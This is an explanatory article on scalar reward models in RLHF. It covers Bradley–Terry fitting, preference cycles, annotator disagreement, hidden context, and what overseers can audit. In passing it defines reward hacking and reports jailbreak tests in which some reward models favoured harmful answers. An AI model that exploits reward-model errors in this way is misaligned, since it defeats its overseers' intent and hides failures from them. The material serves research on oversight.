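# Scalar Reward Models and Direct Preference Estimation: What Overseers Can See

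## From human comparisons to a single score

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its responses. Developers use it when people can recognise a good answer but can't write down a rule for one. They usually start by fitting a second model, the reward model, to the judgments. It takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, so it is called a scalar reward model. Developers then train the language model to produce responses that get high numbers. *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026), a paper on automated judging of responses, describes scalar models fitted to pairwise comparisons as the typical approach.

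A single score works well for an optimizer but may work less well for an overseer, the person or team responsible for checking what a model learned to favour and whether its training went wrong. People who compare responses disagree with each other, judge under circumstances that no dataset records, and sometimes prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. If the score leaves these things out, an overseer cannot find them by checking it.

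### How the training works

OpenAI's InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022), is a well-documented early example. About 40 contractors, called labelers, first wrote good answers to prompts, and the team fine-tuned the language model GPT-3 to imitate them. Labelers then ranked between four and nine responses to each of some 33,000 prompts. The team split each ranking into pairs (nine responses give 36) and trained a reward model to predict which response in a pair a labeler would prefer. The reward model was itself a language model with its last layer removed, and it returned a score instead of predicting the next word.

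In the final step, the team trained the language model, which reinforcement learning calls the policy because it chooses what to do. The policy answers a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) shifts the policy toward answers with higher scores. A penalty counteracts this shift, growing as the policy's word probabilities drift from those of the fine-tuned model it started as. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) note in their survey, *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, that language models often learn to output nonsense without such a penalty.

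Labelers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model, trained with this method, to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. But in the last step of training, the reward model scores the policy's answers in place of labelers, who don't judge them unless the team stops to collect new comparisons.

### The Bradley–Terry model and its loss

The score is derived from preference probabilities. The preference probability P(a ≻ b) is the chance that a randomly drawn judgment prefers response a to response b for a given prompt. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) treats these probabilities as the information that a set of comparisons encodes, whatever process generated the comparisons. Converting the probabilities to scores requires an assumption, usually the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from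 1952.

Lambert, in *Lecture 2*, of a course on RLHF, derives it in a few lines. Each response has a positive strength p, and the chance that a beats b is a's share of the two strengths, p(a)/(p(a) + p(b)). Writing each strength as e^r lets the score r take any value, positive or negative, and the formula becomes

P(a ≻ b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give a probability of 50%. If one score leads by 1, about 73% of judgments go to the leader, rising to 88% for a lead of 2 and 95% for a lead of 3. The difference between two scores is the log odds of the preference, the logarithm of P/(1 − P).

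To fit the scores, developers use a loss, a number that is small when the model predicts the data well. For one comparison with winner w and loser l, it is

loss = −log σ(r(w) − r(l)).

The loss is 0.13 if the reward model scores the winner 2 points above the loser, and 2.13 if it scores the loser 2 points above the winner. Training lowers the average loss over all comparisons. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) observes that this is a logistic regression on score differences.

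Only the differences between scores are meaningful, and only for responses to the same prompt. Adding 5 to the score of every response to a prompt changes neither the probabilities nor the loss. Ouyang and colleagues therefore had to set a zero point by hand, shifting the scores so that the labelers' own demonstrations averaged 0. Labelers never compare a poem written for one prompt with tax advice written for another, so a score of 3 for the poem and 1 for the advice does not mean the poem is better. *From Approximation to Emergence*, a treatise on the theory of deep learning, treats the Bradley–Terry model as an approximation of a complicated feedback process near the data at hand, not as a claim that human values are scalar.

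### Forty-five probabilities and nine differences

A prompt with n responses has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, each with its own preference probability. Scores provide only n − 1 independent differences, because one response's score can be fixed at zero and each of the others needs one number. Ten responses therefore have 45 preference probabilities but only 9 independent score differences.

The formula closes the gap by making log odds additive. If 73% of judgments prefer a to b and 73% prefer b to c, then a's score is 2 higher than c's, and the formula requires that 88% prefer a to c. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, proves more generally that scores can reproduce a set of preference probabilities exactly only if the log odds sum to zero around every closed loop of comparisons. A Condorcet cycle, in which majorities prefer a to b, b to c and c to a, breaks this condition. The condition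 can also fail when every majority agrees on the order a, b, c. For example, if 73% prefer a to c as well, no scores fit exactly. With equal numbers of judgments on each pair, the best-fitting scores predict about 66% for a over b, 66% for b over c and 80% for a over c.

The fitting procedure still produces scores when the condition fails. Pukdee and colleagues show that it finds the nearest set of probabilities that the formula permits, using a measure of distance that weights each pair by how often it occurs in the data. The scores therefore depend partly on which comparisons the developers chose to collect.

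Xing does the same count on real votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare answers from two language models. Here the scored items are whole models. After setting aside pairs with few votes, Xing has 32 models and 74 pairs. Scores for 32 models have only 31 free differences, so 43 dimensions of possible variation remain that no scores can express.

Counts like these only show how much information the compression could lose. If the Bradley–Terry assumption holds, all 45 probabilities follow from nine numbers and the compression loses nothing. A training set also doesn't normally contain 45 probabilities. A labeler who ranks ten responses produces 45 outcomes, each a single judgment. Because all 45 come from one ordering, they cannot contain a cycle, even if the labeler would have produced one by judging the pairs separately.

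### Where information can go

Fitting the score is one of four steps where information can be lost between a person's opinion and a trained policy. The others are choosing what to ask annotators, pooling their answers, and optimizing the policy.

A binary label records which response won. It can't record a tie, how much better the winner was, or the reason for the choice. Ties are common when people can choose them. They made up 31% of the Chatbot Arena votes that Xing started from, and Xing's analysis, like most, excludes them. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes how a reward model trained without reasons relies on patterns across the dataset instead. If most winning responses are detailed or polite, the model may give more weight to detail and politeness even on prompts where neither matters.

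Strength of preference can change which response ought to win. In an example from Casper and colleagues, annotators always value type A responses at 1. They value type B responses at 10 when they notice what is good about them, which happens 40% of the time, and otherwise at 0. Comparisons favour A by 60 to 40, although B's average value is 4. Even splits are also ambiguous. Xing separates comparisons that are "hard because close" from those that are "hard because hidden", where one response is much better but the difference takes effort to see, and both kinds can produce a 50–50 split.

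Some developers do collect finer labels and then throw the detail away. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, give the example of Llama 3, Meta's language model. Its annotators chose among four levels, from "marginally better" to "significantly better". For training, the developers treated the top two levels as the same and discarded the others. (Llama 2 had used strength of preference, by demanding a wider score gap for stronger preferences. According to Lambert, the Llama 3 team dropped this because the improvement shrank at scale.) Liu and colleagues propose to keep the grades. Each label becomes a value Z between 0 and 1, with 1 for a clear win by response a, 0.75 for "slightly better" and 0.5 for a tie, and the loss becomes

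loss = −Z log σ(r(a) − r(b)) − (1 − Z) log σ(r(b) − r(a)).

This is the ordinary loss when Z is 0 or 1, and for a tie it is lowest when the two scores are equal. In their experiments, finer scales made reward models more accurate on both familiar and unfamiliar data, and adding a certain share of tied pairs also helped.

Their theory assumes that graded labels average out to the preference probability, and the proposed annotator instructions define "slightly better" to mean that 75% of the population would prefer the response. A graded label is then an estimate of a vote share. The finer scale reduces the amount of data needed, but an unlimited supply of binary labels would lead to the same scores. Labels defined this way do not record how much any one person cares about the difference.

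In the three early RLHF projects that Casper and colleagues cite in their survey, annotators agreed with each other or with the researchers between 63% and 77% of the time. If developers merge the labels by majority vote, a 70 to 30 split becomes a plain win. If they keep every label but remove the annotators' names, they preserve the split, but nobody can tell whether the same people are in the minority each time, so a lasting minority view looks the same as scattered careless mistakes. According to the survey, standard practice models differences between evaluators as noise, which lets the majority's preference prevail.

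Fitting removes any pattern in the probabilities that the formula excludes. When every pair is equally common in the data, the fitted scores rank the responses by Borda count, which is their average probability of being preferred to the others. The score also merges different qualities. Lambert's *Lecture 8*, from the same course, lists helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness, tone, format and length among the things that go into it, along with the annotator's culture and on-screen interface. An accurate but curt answer can therefore get the same score as a charming but vague one.

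Training the policy can discard even the information that the score retains. If one response scores 0.4 higher than another, about 60% of judgments favour it, but a policy that simply maximizes the score will give that response every time. The penalty for drifting from the starting model reduces this effect, but Casper and colleagues report that reinforcement learning still makes a model's outputs less varied. One study in their survey found that models trained with RLHF expressed a narrow range of political views. Less variety is not always a fault. An assistant that is 90% sure the answer is yes should say "probably" every time, rather than "yes" nine times in ten and "no" the tenth.

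### Lost or only hidden

Information is lost if nobody recorded it, and hidden if a record exists but doesn't appear in what the overseer is looking at. If an annotator thought two responses were equally good but had no way to mark a tie, that opinion is lost. Meta collected Llama 3's "slightly better" labels and may still have them, so they may only be hidden. According to Lambert, almost everyone reduces the comparisons to chosen and rejected for training and keeps ratings separately. The InstructGPT labelers also rated overall quality from 1 to 7 when they evaluated outputs, and marked whether a response invented facts or gave harmful advice, but the reward model's loss uses none of this.

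Much of the information that the fitting step removes can therefore be recovered if the raw comparisons are on file. An overseer who has them can look for loops or fit a different kind of model. A developer's own staff could retrieve them with a database query, but an outside auditor may not have access. In the preference data chapter of the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert writes that as of 2026 no open model comes with fully open human preference data and the methods behind it. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, complained that developers had also rarely released reward models or evaluated them rigorously, while the finished language models got heavy scrutiny.

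### What an overseer can check

An overseer may have some or all of five things in hand.

| Material | What it allows |
|---|---|
| Raw labels | Counting ties, looking for loops, fitting another model |
| Annotator identities, or codes that stand for them | Telling a lasting minority from scattered mistakes |
| The reward model | Scoring new responses, including ones written to expose errors |
| Score logs from training | Seeing when scores rose, and on which responses |
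| The policy | Reading what the training finally produced |

Casper and colleagues propose a list of details that companies should disclose to the public or to auditors. It covers how the company chose its evaluators, what type of feedback they gave, how consistent they were with each other, and whether the loss treats disagreement as noise. It does not cover the evaluators' identities, so an auditor who had it all could learn how often evaluators disagreed but not whether the same ones kept disagreeing.

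Auditability and failure detection are two tests that apply to any of these materials. Auditability is how well a person can determine, from the data and the trained model, what the training rewards and why. Failure detection is how early and reliably people find errors, preferably before the policy has learned to exploit them. In reward hacking, the policy exploits such errors to raise its measured reward without doing what the designers wanted.

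A model can pass one test and fail the other. Casper and colleagues mention that it may help to train several reward models on the same comparisons and watch for responses on which their scores diverge. Divergence signals a possible problem but doesn't explain it. Conversely, a reward model can give a readable score for each of five named qualities, with all five too high because a confident tone misled the annotators. Asking people whether they like the policy's answers may not catch this mistake. The survey points out that this common way of evaluating a reward model relies on human approval, the same signal used to train it, so training and evaluation tend to fail together.

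### The case against the single score

Complaints about scalar reward models often run several claims together. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) grants that they lead the main benchmarks for reward models but calls their scores opaque. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of explicit grading criteria, holds that learned rankings are opaque and brittle, while learned criteria are interpretable. Spelled out, the argument that overseers should want something other than a scalar reward model has four premises:

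1. Human feedback contains structure that is not noise, such as preferences that run in a circle, effects of unrecorded circumstances, and lasting disagreement between people.
2. One score per response cannot carry that structure.
3. Overseers cannot easily get it from anywhere else.
4. Other models preserve it, in a form that people can check and that exposes failures.

The argument needs all four premises. If the first is false, the single score discards only error. The second is largely mathematical, while the third is about institutions and who keeps which files. On the third, Lambert describes an "unaudited gap" in which outsiders cannot check whether a trained model reflects the instructions annotators received, because companies keep their RLHF data closed.

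The fourth premise combines three claims: that the alternatives preserve the structure, that people can read it in them, and that reading it reveals errors. Some alternatives return a probability for each pair of responses, others return a distribution of scores or a separate score for each quality, and direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model. A model that returns a probability for each pair could represent cyclic preferences perfectly and still be a neural network with billions of parameters that nobody can read.

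## Intransitive preferences

Preferences are transitive if A beats C whenever A beats B and B beats C. Preferences based on scores are always transitive because numbers have an order, but majority preferences can form a Condorcet cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. No set of scores can agree with all three majorities in such a cycle.

If majority preferences contain no cycles or ties, some set of scores ranks every pair the way the majority does. An exact Bradley–Terry fit also requires the log odds to sum to zero around every loop of comparisons. When they don't, the fitted scores can disagree with the majority order even though other scores would match it. Suppose 55% of judgments favour A over B, 55% favour A over C, and 95% favour B over C. The majorities give the order A, B, C. With equal numbers of judgments on each pair, the fitted scores follow the Borda count, which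 ranks options by their average win rate. That rate is 55% for A and 70% for B, so the reward model ranks B first.

### Three annotators and a cycle

Three annotators rank three responses to the same prompt:

- Annotator 1: A ≻ B ≻ C
- Annotator 2: B ≻ C ≻ A
- Annotator 3: C ≻ A ≻ B

Each annotator's ranking is consistent, and the cycle appears only when developers pool the rankings. Annotators 1 and 3 prefer A to B, annotators 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and annotators 2 and 3 prefer C to A, so each of these preferences has a 2/3 majority. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) gives the same example with thirds of a population in place of single annotators.

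The best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three responses the same score, so it predicts an even split for every pair. The scores are equal because each response wins 2/3 of its judgments against one rival and 1/3 against the other, which gives all three a Borda count of 1/2.

The loss hardly shows the problem. A model that predicted the true 2/3 for each pair would have an average loss of

−(2/3) ln(2/3) − (1/3) ln(1/3) = 0.637 nats

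per comparison (a nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms). No model can do better, because individual judgments vary. The equal scores have a loss of ln 2, or 0.693 nats, so the cycle costs less than 0.06 nats per comparison.

An overseer who reads these scores sees three equally good responses. The reward model would give the same scores, with the same loss, if the annotators had no preferences and chose at random. To tell the two cases apart, the overseer needs repeated judgments of the same pairs, about 53 of them on average before the data favour the cycle over even splits by 20 to 1. Preference datasets often hold only one judgment per pair. In practice, the overseer also sees a loss averaged over thousands of prompts, where the effect of one cycle is too small to notice.

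Equal scores are arguably fair here, since each response loses to one of the others by the same margin. They don't train the policy to favour any of the three, so its choice among them depends on its starting model. The overseer can't tell from the scores that, whichever response the policy gives, two thirds of the annotators would have preferred a particular other one.

### Transitive and cyclic components

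Most sets of preferences are neither perfectly consistent nor purely circular. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, separate the two parts with a result from game theory that Balduzzi and colleagues published in 2019. Let s(a, b) be the log odds that a beats b. Any table of such log odds splits in exactly one way into

s(a, b) = f(a) − f(b) + c(a, b).

The first part, f(a) − f(b), is the transitive component, a difference between two scores called potentials. The second part, c(a, b), is the cyclic component, which for each response averages to zero across the others. If the set of responses is finite and the potentials sum to zero, averaging a's row of the table, including the zero for a against itself, leaves only f(a).

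Suppose the log odds s(A, B) and s(B, C) are both 1, so about 73% of judgments favour A over B and 73% favour B over C. If s(A, C) = 0.8, then 69% favour A over C and there is no Condorcet cycle. A's row average is (0 + 1 + 0.8)/3 = 0.6, B's is 0, and C's is −0.6. If s(A, C) = −0.4 instead, 60% favour C over A, which creates a cycle, and the row averages shrink to 0.2, 0 and −0.2. The table shows each log odds as the sum of its transitive and cyclic parts.

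| Pair | No Condorcet cycle | Condorcet cycle |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 = 0.6 + 0.4 | 1 = 0.2 + 0.8 |
| B over C | 1 = 0.6 + 0.4 | 1 = 0.2 + 0.8 |
| A over C | 0.8 = 1.2 − 0.4 | −0.4 = 0.4 − 0.8 |
| Cyclic share of squared size | 18% | 89% |

The last row comes from squaring the entries and adding them up. In the first case, the squared log odds sum to 2.64, of which the cyclic parts account for 0.48. The two components are orthogonal, so their sums of squares add up to the total.

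The first case has a cyclic component of 18%, but a search for Condorcet cycles would miss it because every majority agrees with the order A, B, C. With three responses, a cyclic component below one third never produces a Condorcet cycle, one above two thirds always does, and one in between may or may not. In the three-annotator example, the row averages are all zero and the cyclic component is 100%.

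Bradley–Terry scores are close to these potentials but not identical, because fitting them minimizes log loss rather than squared error in the log odds. In the second case, the fitted model predicts that 59% of judgments favour A over C, so an overseer would see an unremarkable preference for A when 60% of judgments actually favour C.

Anyone with enough judgments per pair can compute the cyclic share from the raw comparisons without training a model. A unanimous pair has infinite log odds unless the analyst smooths the counts. Small samples inflate the share because random errors rarely cancel around a loop, so the analyst needs a benchmark, such as the share that a consistent ordering with the same amount of noise would produce.

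### When cycles are unavoidable

Liu, Long and colleagues prove that, if no pair is tied, a reward model can represent the majority preferences among a set of responses if and only if the set contains no Condorcet cycle. Representing these preferences only requires giving a higher score to the response the majority prefers in each pair, so the result covers every scalar reward model, not just Bradley–Terry ones. If majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, the scores would have to satisfy r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A), which is impossible. Without a cycle, the majority preferences rank the responses, and any scores that decrease down the ranking represent them.

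To find intransitive preferences, an overseer only has to check triples, because any longer cycle contains a cycle of three. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats D, and D beats A. If C beats A, then A, B and C form a cycle. If A beats C, then A, C and D form one.

A cycle doesn't always prevent scores from ranking the best response first. In another example from the same paper, three responses form a cycle with majorities of 51%, 51% and 54%, and a fourth response beats each of them with majorities between 51% and 53%. No set of scores can match every majority, but Bradley–Terry scores still rank the fourth response first, so a policy trained to maximize the score would produce the response that majorities prefer to every other.

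The second main result concerns how often cycles arise. The authors first assume that every labeler ranks the responses independently and that all rankings are equally likely. They then extend the result to the Luce model, in which each response has a positive weight. A labeler's first choice is a given response with probability proportional to its weight, the second choice follows the same rule among those remaining, and so on. With at least three labelers and n responses, the probability of at least one cycle is at least

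1 − c₁e^(−c₂n),

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. As responses multiply, a cycle becomes nearly certain. The authors conclude that reward models cannot fully capture human preferences, and they recommend modelling pairwise preferences directly, as Nash learning does.

The number of triples explains much of the result. If three labelers rank three responses at random, the chance of a cycle is 1 in 18. Ten responses contain 120 triples, so six or seven of them should be cyclic, and 100 responses contain 161,700 triples, of which about 9,000 should be. But the proportion stays at 1 in 18. A near certainty that a cycle exists somewhere is compatible with 94% of triples being consistent. (The authors get a similar figure another way: about 6% of the possible ways to divide a population among the six rankings of three responses produce a cycle.)

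The result also depends on having many responses. InstructGPT's labelers ranked four to nine per prompt, far from the limit in which a cycle is certain. But a policy can write a practically unlimited number of different answers, and the reward model must be able to score any of them.

The independence assumption fails when labelers belong to groups with shared tastes, because they don't draw their rankings separately from one distribution. Three equal groups with the rankings in the example above always produce a cycle. If more than half of the labelers share a single ranking, no cycle can occur.

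Cycles are also rarer when labelers share a sense of quality, which the Luce model can represent by giving better responses larger weights. If three responses have weights 9, 3 and 1, each labeler prefers the first to the second with probability 75% and the first to the third with probability 90%, and the chance that three labelers produce a cycle falls from 5.6% with equal weights to 0.8%. But the theorem requires all weights to lie between two fixed bounds, so as the number of responses grows, more and more of them must have nearly equal weights, and cycles arise easily among such responses.

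The Luce model also limits what the theorem implies about populations. The chance that a labeler ranks a above b is a's share of their two weights, which is the Bradley–Terry formula, so the population as a whole has no cycle and a scalar reward model fits it perfectly. The cycles in the theorem come from polling a fixed number of labelers, and the constants depend on that number. If the responses are fixed and have unequal weights, polling more labelers makes the cycles disappear. In a population of three equal groups with opposed rankings, by contrast, polling more people would only confirm the cycle. The theorem is therefore good evidence that the votes of small panels contain cycles, but weak evidence that people's underlying preferences do.

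### What the reward model can tell apart

Impossibility results of this kind usually start from a fixed list of distinct responses. A reward model converts each response into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and computes the score from that, so two responses with the same embedding get the same score. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) examines how this changes the problem.

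They take a cycle in which each of three responses beats the next with probability 2/3, and describe each response by two yes-or-no features. A has only the first, B has only the second, and C has both. If the embedding keeps only the first feature, the reward model can't distinguish A from C. B beats one of them and loses to the other by the same margin, so on average it ties with the merged pair, and the reward model has no cycle to fit. If the embedding keeps both features, the three responses are distinct. The log odds around the cycle then sum to 3 ln 2, but scalar scores would make them sum to zero, so no scores can reproduce these preferences.

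More generally, they split a reward model's excess loss (how far its loss is above the lowest possible) into two parts that add up to it exactly. The embedding loss measures the preferences lost when the embedding merges responses, and the agreement cost measures how far the remaining preferences are from any that scores could produce. The agreement cost is zero when the embedding treats all responses as the same, because no cycle is left. When the embedding keeps every response distinct, all of the excess loss is agreement cost.

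In the small example, both embeddings give equal scores and a loss of 0.693 nats. Merging the responses changes the reason for the excess loss without reducing it. An overseer who groups responses by the reward model's own embedding may therefore find no cycles even when people's preferences are circular, because the embedding is too coarse to show them.

Dong and colleagues tested the tradeoff on synthetic data, people's ratings of jokes, their rankings of sushi, and human judgments of chatbot answers from the MT-Bench benchmark. As the embeddings gained dimensions, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose. The total was often lowest at an intermediate size. However, a richer embedding that contains the coarser one can reproduce all of its scores, so the best achievable loss on the same data cannot rise as the embedding gains detail. Any rise therefore probably comes from how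 the team fitted the scores. It is safer to conclude that a cycle constrains the reward model only if the embedding separates the responses in it. A richer embedding gives the model more distinctions to learn and can expose more cycles, which the model then has to average out.

### Measured rates

The available rates of intransitivity mostly describe language models acting as judges, which many developers use in place of human annotators. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) collected 1.3 million human preferences between long answers to questions and tested how well three language models could predict them. It also checked whether each model's choices among three answers to the same question formed a cycle. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) ran a similar check with two versions of Llama 3 on UltraFeedback, a collection of prompts with several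 responses each.

| Judge | Source | Intransitive triples |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Jahan and colleagues | 4.7% |
| Llama 4 Scout | Jahan and colleagues | 12.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Jahan and colleagues | 15.3% |
| Llama 3 70B | Tripathi and colleagues | 7.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | Tripathi and colleagues | 10.8% |

The two sets of figures aren't directly comparable. Jahan and colleagues leave out triples in which one answer wins both of the first two comparisons, since the third comparison then can't produce a cycle. Under that rule, a judge choosing at random would produce cycles about 33% of the time, compared with 25% if every triple counted. Tripathi and colleagues count any case in which the judge prefers A to B and B to C but not A to C, which could include ties between A and C. All five models date from 2024 or 2025. In the one comparison within a model family, the larger model was more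 consistent, so current judges may well do better.

Asking a judge for a ranking instead of separate comparisons prevents cycles but doesn't make the judge consistent. Tripathi and colleagues also had the Llama models rank three responses at a time, then replaced one of the three. The replacement reversed the judge's ranking of the other two in 7% to 17% of cases, depending on the model and the order of presentation.

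Published cycle rates for human annotators of model responses are scarce. Jahan and colleagues' dataset, *LFQA-HP-1M*, contains more than a million human preferences, but the cycle rates they report are for the models. Most preference data cannot show how often human preferences form cycles. Detecting a cycle among three responses requires judgments of all three pairs, and many datasets have only two responses per prompt. If people rank the responses instead, no one person's answers can contain a cycle. In the dataset's largest source, a collection from Reddit and Stack Exchange, readers' preferences between comments are inferred partly from the comments' scores. Because scores put the comments in order, the resulting labels cannot form a cycle even if the readers' preferences did.

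*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) measured how consistent individual annotators are. Ten people judged pairs of responses and then judged them again three days later. They preferred the same response again 73.9% of the time if they had first called it "much better" and 58.6% of the time if they had called it "slightly better".

Inconsistency of this size would produce many cycles even if preferences were transitive. Suppose a person has a fixed, transitive order of preference, and each judgment matches it with probability p, independently of the others. Judgments of the three pairs among A, B and C then form a cycle with probability p(1 − p), while two judgments of the same pair disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). The cycle rate is therefore half the disagreement rate, or about 13% for pairs like the "much better" ones and 21% for pairs like the "slightly better" ones. These figures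 are somewhat too high, because a repeat judgment of "about the same" also counts as a disagreement, but they are as large as the rates for language-model judges. A cycle rate based on one judgment per pair is therefore little evidence of whether anyone's preferences are really circular. Establishing that requires repeated judgments and a test that allows for noise.

### Noise or several orderings

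*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) reports such a test on seven open-weight language models. The models compared every pair among 50 items in each of four tasks: which joke is funnier, which of two people a runaway car should hit, which city is larger, and which isotope has the longer half-life. Each model judged each pair many times, with four wordings of the prompt and both orders of presentation.

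The test relies on strong stochastic transitivity, which holds for any judge that has one underlying ordering and adds the same kind of random noise to every item. If such a judge chooses A over B and B over C at least half the time each, it must choose A over C at least as often as the higher of those two rates. This condition is stricter than the absence of cycles. The earlier example with 73%, 73% and 69% has no cycle but violates the condition, because 69% is less than 73%. Bradley–Terry is stricter still and would require 88% instead of 69%.

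The researchers compared the size of the violations with what a single noisy ordering would produce by chance. They rejected the single ordering in nearly all cases, and the violations remained significant even with the wording and order of presentation held fixed. In one example, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

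Chawla and colleagues propose that the models mix several orderings, each of them consistent. In their model, each judgment first draws one of K orderings at random, with ordering k having probability πₖ. It then follows a Bradley–Terry model with that ordering's scores, except for a fraction αₖ of judgments that are coin tosses:

P(a ≻ b) = Σₖ πₖ [αₖ/2 + (1 − αₖ) σ(rₖ(a) − rₖ(b))].

The three-annotator cycle has the same structure, with three orderings that each have probability 1/3.

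The mixture of orderings often predicted held-out judgments better than a single ordering did. On the runaway-car task, the effective number of orderings (which counts common orderings more than rare ones) ranged from 1.00 for Google's Gemma 4 31B to 4.89 for DeepSeek-R1 14B. It was 2.57 for human answers to the same dilemmas. The human figure pools many people, so it doesn't show whether individuals switch between orderings or different people hold different ones.

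The mixture doesn't explain everything. In 8 of the 28 combinations of model and task, it reduced to a single ordering, even though the earlier test had found violations that no single ordering with uniform noise can explain. The paper mentions two other possible sources: comparisons along several dimensions at once, and noise that is correlated between items. The models behave as if they were drawing from several orderings, but the experiment doesn't show what happens inside them, and the paper makes no claim about mechanism.

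Psychologists have had a similar dispute about people. In *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), Amos Tversky offered people gambles in which the chance of winning rose in small steps as the prize fell. The odds of neighbouring gambles looked much the same, so some people chose the larger prize. The difference in odds between the two extremes was obvious, and there the same people chose the better odds, so their preferences formed a cycle. Tversky had selected participants who showed signs of this pattern in a preliminary session, so the experiment showed that such cycles can happen but didn't measure how common they are.

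Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, objected to the way such studies identify a cycle. Tversky looked at what each person chose most often over repeated trials. But someone who switches between consistent orderings from one trial to the next can produce a cycle of majorities without ever having a circular preference. For three items, a mixture of consistent orderings has to satisfy

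1 ≤ P(A ≻ B) + P(B ≻ C) + P(C ≻ A) ≤ 2,

because every consistent ordering agrees with one or two of these three statements. Regenwetter and colleagues found that Tversky's data and their own new data were largely compatible with such mixtures. The 2/3 cycle adds up to exactly 2, so it passes their test as well, although only just.

Research on reward models doesn't always reflect this dispute. Huang and colleagues, for example, cite Tversky among their evidence that human preferences are often circular. A scalar reward model cannot represent a cycle whichever side is right, but the dispute affects what an overseer should look for. If a person's preferences are truly circular, there is no underlying ordering to recover, but if a cycle comes from mixing consistent orderings, an overseer who knows who judged, or by what criterion, could separate them.

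### Cycles as label errors

A third possibility is that cycles are mostly mistakes, which developers should find and fix. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, do something similar for preference labels in general by removing pairs whose labels look wrong or correcting the labels.

Their results are good evidence that careful cleaning helps. The team collected 40 million preference pairs and kept 26 million after checks by people, language models and earlier reward models. They then trained ordinary Bradley–Terry reward models on the remaining pairs. The best 8-billion-parameter model averaged 85.8 across seven benchmarks and beat every other open reward model the team compared, including much larger ones. When the team reversed the labels of discarded pairs and added these to the training data, the average rose to 88.6. If most of the discarded labels had reflected real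 but unusual preferences, reversing them should have lowered the average on those benchmarks.

More careful human labeling helped too. In a smaller experiment, labels from annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses improved the starting reward model by 0.4 points. Labels from annotators who also had search engines, other tools and guidelines for each pair improved it by 3.2 points.

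The filter cannot distinguish a mistaken cycle from a real one. In the large automatic stage, the pipeline keeps a pair if the current reward model agrees with its label, and otherwise sends it to language models to be judged again. A scalar reward model can never agree with all three labels in a cycle, so at least one label fails this check, whether or not anyone made a mistake. The benchmarks don't show which cycles are real either, since they mostly measure agreement with fixed labels. The Skywork team acknowledges that not all discarded pairs are wrong and that a single reward model may fail to capture conflicting preferences, but it did not examine the reversed pairs further.

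Correcting a real cycle means favoring some annotators over others. In the three-annotator example, treating the majority for C over A as an error and reversing it gives A ≻ B ≻ C, annotator 1's ranking. Reversing the majority for A over B gives annotator 2's ranking, and reversing the one for B over C gives annotator 3's. The pooled comparisons provide no reason to choose one ranking over another, and the corrected data look consistent whichever is chosen.

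Collecting more judgments before correcting anything would help show the cause of the cycle. If it comes from random mistakes around a shared ordering, it should fade as judgments accumulate. If it persists and the labels carry annotator codes, an overseer can check whether each annotator's own judgments are consistent. In the example, all three annotators are consistent, so there is no error to fix.

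## Unrecorded context and annotator disagreement

An overseer who knows who made each judgment can explain the three-annotator cycle, but a scalar reward model never receives that information. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call such information hidden context, which is anything that affects people's feedback but that the model does not get as input.

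In their framework, a response a has a utility u(a, z), where z is the hidden context and varies from one judgment to the next. The pooled comparisons show only an average over z:

P(a ≻ b) = Pr[u(a, z) > u(b, z)] + ½ Pr[u(a, z) = u(b, z)].

For a fixed z, annotators always choose the response with the higher utility, and they choose either response with equal probability if the utilities are tied. Apart from this random tie-breaking, judgments of the same pair differ only because z differs.

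### Kinds of hidden context

The most obvious kind of unrecorded context is who judged, and another is the criterion they used. Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset combines comparisons that annotators made by helpfulness with comparisons they made by harmlessness, and a reward model trained on both has no input indicating which criterion produced a given label. The context also includes circumstances such as the day of the week or events in the annotator's life. Finally, z can be passing noise, like a slip of attention. Adding an independent, normally distributed error to each response's utility gives the Thurstone–Mosteller model, a close relative of Bradley–Terry.

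The reward model takes the prompt as input, so the prompt is not hidden context. A scalar model can learn that people want a short answer to one question and a long answer to another. Sometimes the prompt also reveals context that nobody recorded. In HH-RLHF, most harmlessness prompts were attempts to elicit bad behaviour, so reward models could infer from the prompt whether responses had been judged on helpfulness or harmlessness. To hide the criterion, Siththaranjan and colleagues had GPT-3.5 relabel half of the data by the opposite one.

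They then trained ordinary scalar models and tested them on jailbreaks, prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A model trained only on harmlessness labels scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 3.7% of these prompts, but it picked the more helpful of two ordinary answers only 49.5% of the time. A model trained on the combined labels scored the harmful answer higher for 25.1% of the jailbreaks and picked the more helpful answer 68.2% of the time. Its scores don't show that two criteria are competing.

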